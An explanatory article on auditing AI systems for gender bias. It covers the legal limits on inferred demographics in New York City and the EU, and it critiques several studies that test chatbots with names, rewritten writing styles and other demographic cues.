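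The results varied between lists. Rankings of equestrians based on inferred labels were fairly close overall to those based on the original labels, but most still placed Asian men too low. In some cases the correction disadvantaged a group that the original ranking had not. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not give inferred demographic data to such algorithms unless the inferences are "extremely accurate".

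They also considered algorithms that account for uncertainty about each person's group. These can be fair on average over many rankings but can't guarantee that any particular ranking is fair. The researchers think that might be acceptable for online dating but not for hiring, where a candidate may appear in only one search that matters.

### What the law allows auditors to use

New York City bans guessed demographics from its required audits of hiring and promotion software. Its Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity,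 and by combinations of the two, and "imputed or inferred data cannot be used".

Auditors also have to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, which gives a ratio of 0.80. If the gender labels were 75 percent accurate and their errors were unrelated to selection, the rates would appear to be 42.5 and 47.5 percent, and the ratio would rise to 0.89. The ban prevents employers from making a tool look fairer in this way.

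The data can still be poor, however. Applicants can decline to state their sex or race, and the published summary must give the number of people in an "unknown" category. If the tool selects these people at different rates, the audit can be wrong even though it contains no guesses. When there are too few real records, an auditor may use test data, and DCWP requires only that its source be explained. An audit may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which could exclude non-binary applicants even where an employer records them. The law does not require an employer to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

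The European Union has focused on permission to use sensitive data. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The article covers only bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. A moderation filter is probably not a high-risk system, so its owner could now rely on Article 4a but could not have relied on the original provision.

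The conditions are strict. The organization must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must limit access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It also may not give other parties access, which, read literally, would stop a network from giving the data to an outside auditor.

Article 4a applies only to the kinds of data that the GDPR specially protects, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists beside the text. Gender is not on that list, so an auditor who only compares women with men needs an ordinary legal basis but not its exception. The article is relevant when an auditor wants to know whether a filter treats Black women differently from white women, or lesbians differently from straight women. It doesn't require anyone to look for such differences in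 systems that are not high-risk.

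## Testing whether text systems respond to gendered writing

An auditor can look for unequal treatment by preparing two versions of one request that differ only in a demographic cue and comparing the answers. A demographic cue is a signal of group membership, such as a name, a stated identity or a way of writing. Because the auditor chooses the cue, this method avoids the errors that come from guessing authors' gender.

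The method is older than chatbots. In a well-known 2004 study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out thousands of fictitious job applications. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal. An auditor can test a language model on millions of such pairs. But a model often gives different answers to the same question, so the auditor also needs to know how much the answers vary when the input stays the same.

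### Changing only the name

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used this feature to test six of OpenAI's models. As OpenAI researchers, they could draw on millions of real chats. They had a model answer the first message of a chat for users with typically female names and for users with typically male ones. They could not replay whole chats, because a user's later messages depend on the earlier answers.

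GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Because such differences can arise by chance, the researchers subtracted the share of pairs that reversed a stereotype from the share that fitted one. If 0.3 percent of pairs fitted a stereotype and 0.2 percent reversed one, the net rate would be 0.1 percent.

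On a random sample of chats, the net rate was below 0.1 percent for every model. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes, with a rate above 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1 percent for the others. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant gender difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers. GPT-4o's judgments about gender stereotypes correlated strongly with those of human raters (0.86), though that check covered only 50 pairs.

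The rate was also roughly twice as high when ChatGPT got the name from its memory of earlier chats as when it got the name from custom instructions, which users write themselves.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing names cannot reveal bias related to writing style or topic. Both answers in a pair respond to the same message. If ChatGPT gave worse answers to hesitant requests, both answers in the pair would be equally bad, and the audit would show no difference between them.

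Gender cues may affect the tone of an answer more than its quality. According to *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), models wrote more affectionate, polite and communal messages and arguments for prompts with a female cue than for prompts with a male one. For messages, this gap was larger with GPT-5 than with the older GPT-4.1.

### Rewriting the request

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, changed the wording of 427 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Users asked for help with an email in 200 of the requests, a job application in 200, and a resignation letter in 27.

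GPT-4 rewrote every request twice. For the women's version, the researchers told it to add hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and words like "we" and "our". For the men's version, they told it to be direct and assertive and to avoid hedges and emotional language. One user had asked for a cover letter for a sailing instructor. GPT-4 began the men's version with "Compose an opening cover letter" and wrote in the women's version that "maybe we could work together to sort of polish up" the letter.

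The researchers gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model, all released in 2023 or 2024. Replies to the women's version were generally easier to read and used shorter words. The pattern was clearest for emails and job applications. For resignation letters, Gemma and Mistral showed no significant differences, but with only 27 requests the study could easily have missed some.

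The next table shows averages for GPT-4. The formality score rises with nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with pronouns, verbs and adverbs. The school grade estimates reading difficulty from word and sentence length. The grades and word counts come from a repeat of the experiment in which the researchers also varied a name.

| Document | Formality, women's version | Formality, men's version | School grade, women's | School grade, men's | Words, women's | Words, men's |
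|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emails | 60.2 | 63.1 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 201 | 212 |
| Job applications | 66.0 | 67.7 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 284 | 284 |
| Resignation letters | 59.7 | 61.0 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 259 | 262 |

The differences in formality and school grade are significant for emails and job applications. In their main text, Van Koevering and Field also report a significant difference in formality for resignation letters, but their appendix gives a *p*-value of 0.24, which is not significant.

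The effects of style, which the researchers call large, amounted to less than half a school grade, a difference few readers would notice. Word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails in the main experiment and for no type of document in the repeat, though the researchers describe the replies to the women's version as shorter. In one result that went the other way, GPT-4's emails had a slightly more varied vocabulary, which the researchers count as a sign of sophistication, after the women's version.

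Small differences could still affect how readers judge the writer. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of its own documents and pick the one whose author seemed more competent. It picked the document written for the men's version 25 times and the one for the women's version 11 times, with 67 ties and two unusable answers. The researchers treat this as a preliminary check, and nobody has repeated it with human readers.

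### Whether the models only echoed the user

GPT-4 might reply less formally to less formal prompts simply because it mirrors their style. The two versions of the prompts differed in formality by about 15 points, far more than the replies did. To test for mirroring, Van Koevering and Field measured how well each property of a prompt predicted the same property of the reply. The prompts never explained more than 34 percent of the variation between replies, and they explained about 8 percent for the formality of emails. The researchers conclude that mirroring can't account for the results.

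These percentages don't justify that conclusion, because the difference between the two versions is itself a small part of the variation. When two groups of equal size differ by *d* standard deviations, the share of all variation that lies between the groups is

*d*² / (*d*² + 4)

With a *d* of 0.4, this is only 3.8 percent. A property of the prompts that explains 8 percent of the variation could therefore account for the whole difference.

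The researchers also counted how many hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and collective words reappeared in the replies. GPT-4's emails contained 1.5 hedges on average after the women's version and 1.0 after the men's. These features explained only part of the differences in complexity, which is better evidence against simple mirroring, but a model can mirror an informal request in many other ways. A more direct test would compare replies to the two versions after adjusting for the prompts' length, formality and complexity.

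Politeness is a clear exception to mirroring. The women's version had at least seven times as many polite expressions as the men's, but the replies to the two versions did not differ significantly in politeness.

In one published example, a model responded to "Let's compose an email together" with a friendly introduction followed by a draft. The researchers seem to have measured the formality of whole replies. If so, the introduction would lower the score even if the email itself was just as formal.

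A model that writes a less formal cover letter because the request is hesitant would do the same for a hesitant man, so a less formal letter doesn't by itself show that the model is responding to gender. The reason may not matter to someone who needs a cover letter.

### Names in the same experiment

When Van Koevering and Field repeated the experiment, they told the models to sign the document with one of the ten most common female or male names from the 1990 US census. The gender of the name had no significant effect on any measure of GPT-4's replies, while the effects of style were about as large as before. They conclude that an audit based only on names can miss how models respond to style.

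Names may still matter despite this result. An instruction to sign a letter as "Mary" may only specify how the letter should end. The averages are also consistent with an effect too small or variable for the study to detect. With the women's version, for example, GPT-4's emails averaged 193 words when the name was female and 210 when it was male.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Llama model. It identified which version the model was processing with 98.8 percent accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both figures were highest at the fifth of the model's 28 layers, and Van Koevering and Field suggest that the model may use style as a stand-in for gender. But a layer can contain information about both without any connection between them, and the researchers also describe the two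 as largely independent there.

### How well the rewrites represent women and men

The study did not measure any user's gender, so its results depend on how well the two versions represent women's and men's requests. Most of the features come from a tradition that began with the linguist Robin Lakoff's 1973 article *Language and Woman's Place*, which relied largely on her own observations and intuitions. Some of the later support is also weak. Van Koevering and Field cite two studies for the claim that women use tag questions about twice as often as men, but both studies, one of them about *Birds of Prey*, examined film dialogue, which shows how screenwriters think women talk.

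Research on real speech and writing has produced conflicting results. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reviews some of this research, including a 1988 study in which women asked more questions than men. In 2000, a team led by the same researcher concluded that men asked more.

A particular problem is that Van Koevering and Field count "I" and "my" as typical of men. Burger and colleagues found both more common among women on Twitter, and Pang and colleagues found that women used "I" more on Facebook and Weibo. *Modeling Creativity* (2014), which summarizes work by the psychologist James Pennebaker, also lists "I" among the pronouns women use more. Van Koevering and Field's classification is also inconsistent with their own instructions to GPT-4, which were to use "I" more often in the women's version.

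The same instructions called for using "she" and "her" more often. In the sailing example, the women's version mentions "her passion" for the water, although the original request did not give the instructor's gender. A system could therefore be responding to an explicit gender cue, or to the added request to convey passion, rather than to a hesitant style.

GPT-4 also sometimes changed the task. One student had asked for help writing an email to a professor about a homework grade. In the women's version, the student asked for guidance on how to write one, so a model might reasonably have given advice instead of a finished email. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewrites kept the original task, but that count includes rewrites that were only "somewhat similar".

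The women's versions were also less realistic. Raters scored realism from 1 to 5, giving real prompts an average of 4.37, men's versions 4.33 and women's versions 3.35. The study therefore compared fairly natural requests with exaggerated ones. In WildChat, only about 5 percent of the prompts the researchers checked contained a hedge, and fewer than 1 percent contained a tag question. Few women write requests that combine these features as densely as GPT-4 did.

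In the study, four older models gave somewhat simpler answers to requests written in a hesitant, collaborative style. This doesn't show that they gave women simpler answers.

### Several cues for the same gender

An auditor who tests only one cue assumes that other cues for the same group would give a similar result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for race and gender in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts. Simulated users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answers did not depend on gender or race.

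The prompts indicated the user's gender in three ways. Some included the user's first name, from one of three lists, and some stated the gender directly. Others began with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real woman or man, from one of two collections. The models were Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

The researchers divided the average outcome for women by the average outcome for men, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The outcome was the share of "yes" answers for health and legal questions, and the recommended amount for salaries. The table shows the lowest and highest ratios across the different cues.

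| Advice | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.985 to 1.001 | 0.977 to 1.007 | 0.994 to 1.007 |
| Legal | 0.989 to 1.019 | 0.990 to 1.032 | 1.003 to 1.046 |
| Salary | 0.999 to 1.007 | 0.976 to 1.007 | 0.976 to 1.004 |

If Llama recommended a salary of $100,000 to men, it would recommend between $97,600 and $100,700 to women, depending on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results. The exception was OLMo2's legal advice, which favored women with every cue, by 0.3 to 4.6 percent.

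Tonneau and colleagues also compared each cue's conclusion with the one most cues supported for the same model and task. The two disagreed in 14 of 62 cases, or 22.6 percent. The researchers sorted results into three categories (favors women, favors men or no difference), so a cue that showed no difference also counted as disagreeing when most cues favored one gender. The 22.6 percent figure therefore overstates how often an audit with one cue would get the direction wrong, though the researchers describe it that way.

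Results from names never disagreed with the majority vote on gender. This may be partly because the three name lists gave almost identical results and so supplied three votes, usually out of seven. This agreement doesn't show that names are the most accurate cue.

### Why the cue changes the answer

Cues differ in how clearly they convey gender and in what else they convey. As a simplified model, let *g* be the model's response to a user it knows to be a woman rather than a man, and let *s* be how strongly the cue conveys gender, from 0 to 1. Let *o* be the effect of every other difference between the women's cue and the men's. Then

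measured gap = *s* × *g* + *o*

The following figures are invented. They describe a model that recommends $500 more to a user it knows to be a woman.

| Cue | *s* | Effect of gender | Effect of other differences | Measured gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated gender | 1 | +$500 | $0 | +$500 |
| First name | 0.6 | +$300 | −$100 | +$200 |
| Earlier conversation | 0.05 | +$25 | −$800 | −$775 |

The names might also suggest different ages or social classes, and the women's earlier conversations might happen to be about lower-paid work. An auditor who used only conversations would conclude that the model disadvantages women, but an auditor who stated the user's gender would conclude the opposite.

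Tonneau and colleagues measured the strength of cues only for race. When they asked Llama to infer the user's race, it recognized 99 percent of Black users from an explicit statement, between 5 and 11 percent from names and fewer than 2 percent from earlier conversations. The conversations also made the prompts at least four times as long and much more positive in tone.

A cue can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't infer the user's group. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from African-American English, yet its answers changed more with that dialect than the other models' answers did. A model could likewise respond to hedges without inferring that the writer is a woman.

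The study used millions of prompts, but each collection supplied conversations by only 100 women and 100 men, and the researchers reused these conversations with every question. If the 100 women in a collection had unusual interests, adding more questions would not correct the result. All the names and conversations came from groups labelled Black or White, and Tonneau and colleagues warn that the gender results may partly reflect combinations of gender and race.

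### Cues that change more than gender

Two other recent audits have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) had six models give feedback on 600 student essays. In one test they swapped gendered words in the essays, such as "he" and "she". Replacing male words with female ones changed the feedback of all six models more than chance would explain, while the reverse swap had no clear effect. But the words mostly described people in the essays, so the test concerned the gender of those people rather than of the students who wrote about them. The researchers did not use the students' own gender.

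In another test, Du and colleagues told the models that the author was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed one. This changed the feedback from the two GPT models and Llama, but not from the two DeepSeek models and Gemini. The researchers report that feedback for "John" supported students' autonomy more. In a sample of GPT-4o mini's feedback, though, the scores were 28 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. John's and Emily's scores were closer to each other than to that of Alex, whose gender was not stated.

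In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated conversation before health questions and harmful requests. As a rough proxy for gender, they used either an "assertive" or a "mitigated" (polite and tentative) style. In some cases, more than 17 percent of the health answers that had been good became worse when the researchers added conversations that varied in style. They did not report whether the tentative style did more damage than the assertive one, so the study can't show a gender difference. The simulated users also differed in first language and education, and some answers would probably have changed if the researchers had asked the same question again.

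### Errors on women's and men's own writing

Before chatbots, researchers usually asked whether a language tool made more mistakes on one group's writing. The clearest early evidence concerned dialect. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) tested a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of sentences, on tweets. The parser was 80.4 percent accurate on language associated with white users and 64.0 percent on African-American English.

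There is less evidence on gender than on dialect. Garimella and colleagues reported in 2019 that parsers, which are programs that analyze grammar, performed differently on newspaper articles by women and by men. Huang and colleagues found gender gaps in hate speech detection, but their study relied on gender guessed from photographs. No parsing study has found a gender gap as large as the gap between dialects.

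Later results are mixed. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) examined programs that predict which of several users wrote a text. The programs attributed women's texts to women about as often as they attributed men's texts to men. For both genders, they were more likely to attribute a text to a user of the author's gender than to a user of the other gender.

Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, studied prompts by people who had stated their own gender. They first compared real programming conversations from 13 women and 15 men. The women used more pronouns and hedges, and their most frequent word pair was "can you", but both groups usually phrased their requests indirectly. A classifier trained on these prompts correctly predicted the writer's gender for 62 percent of the prompts from a later experiment, where always guessing "man" would have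 been right for 58 percent. Gendered style was therefore much weaker in these real prompts than in GPT-4's rewrites.

In the later experiment, 59 people used a language model of their choice to complete programming tasks. Women's and men's programs passed the tests at similar rates and were of similar quality. With only 97 usable submissions, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in the pass rate.

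Janzen and colleagues then had other language models review the programs, and these approved women's code in 70.6 percent of reviews and men's in 62.9 percent. The researchers regard this as a bias in favor of women, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of reviews. The published counts, 429 reviews of women's code and 638 of men's, fit 39 submissions by women and 58 by men with 11 reviews each. If all the reviews were independent, the 7.7-point gap would be about 2.6 times its standard error. If the 11 reviewers always agreed about a submission, the standard error would be almost 10 points, larger than the gap. The true standard error lies somewhere in between.

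The comparison also can't show what caused the gap. Women and men may have chosen different models to write their code, or the code may have differed in ways the quality measures missed. To isolate style, Janzen and colleagues wrote their own prompts with stereotypically male or female adjectives. The "female" prompts produced longer code that was easier to maintain, and correctness did not change. But the female adjectives emphasized clarity and collaboration, while the male ones emphasized performance and efficiency. Programmers of any gender would expect a request for clear code to give a different result from a request for efficient code.

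### From a style to the people who use it

Each design answers a different question about gender.

| Design | What the auditor compares | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Changed name or stated gender | The same request from "Mary" and "John" | The system responds to that cue |
| Rewritten request | The same task in two styles | The system responds to a way of writing, whoever uses it |
| Requests from people who stated their gender | Women's own requests and men's own requests | Women and men get different results, for whatever reason |

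An effect of style leads to a difference between women and men only to the extent that they use the style at different rates. If it has the same effect for everyone, its contribution to the average gap is

(share of women who use it − share of men who use it) × effect of the style

Suppose that hedging lowers the school grade of a reply by 0.4, about what Van Koevering and Field found for all their changes together. Suppose also that women hedge in 6.8 percent of their requests and men in 3.4 percent, which gives an average close to the rate in WildChat. The average replies to women and men would then differ by 0.034 × 0.4, or about 0.014 of a school grade, which an audit of actual users would probably never detect. But any man or woman who hedges in every request would get the full effect each time.

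A comparison of actual users has the opposite weakness, because men and women may request different kinds of documents. Suppose 60 percent of women's requests were for emails and 40 percent for job applications, and the proportions were reversed for men. At the reading levels in the earlier table, replies to men would average about three-quarters of a school grade harder to read, even if writing style and gender had no effect on the model's output. Comparing replies to requests for the same kind of document would remove that difference, but men and women might still want different content.

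The designs are more informative together. An auditor could collect requests from people who have stated their gender, including non-binary people, and compare the answers within each task. These requests would contain hedges as often as people really use them. The auditor could then remove only the hedges and run the requests again, and separately change only the name. If the gap between women and men shrank without the hedges, style would be part of the cause. None of these studies has combined all three steps.
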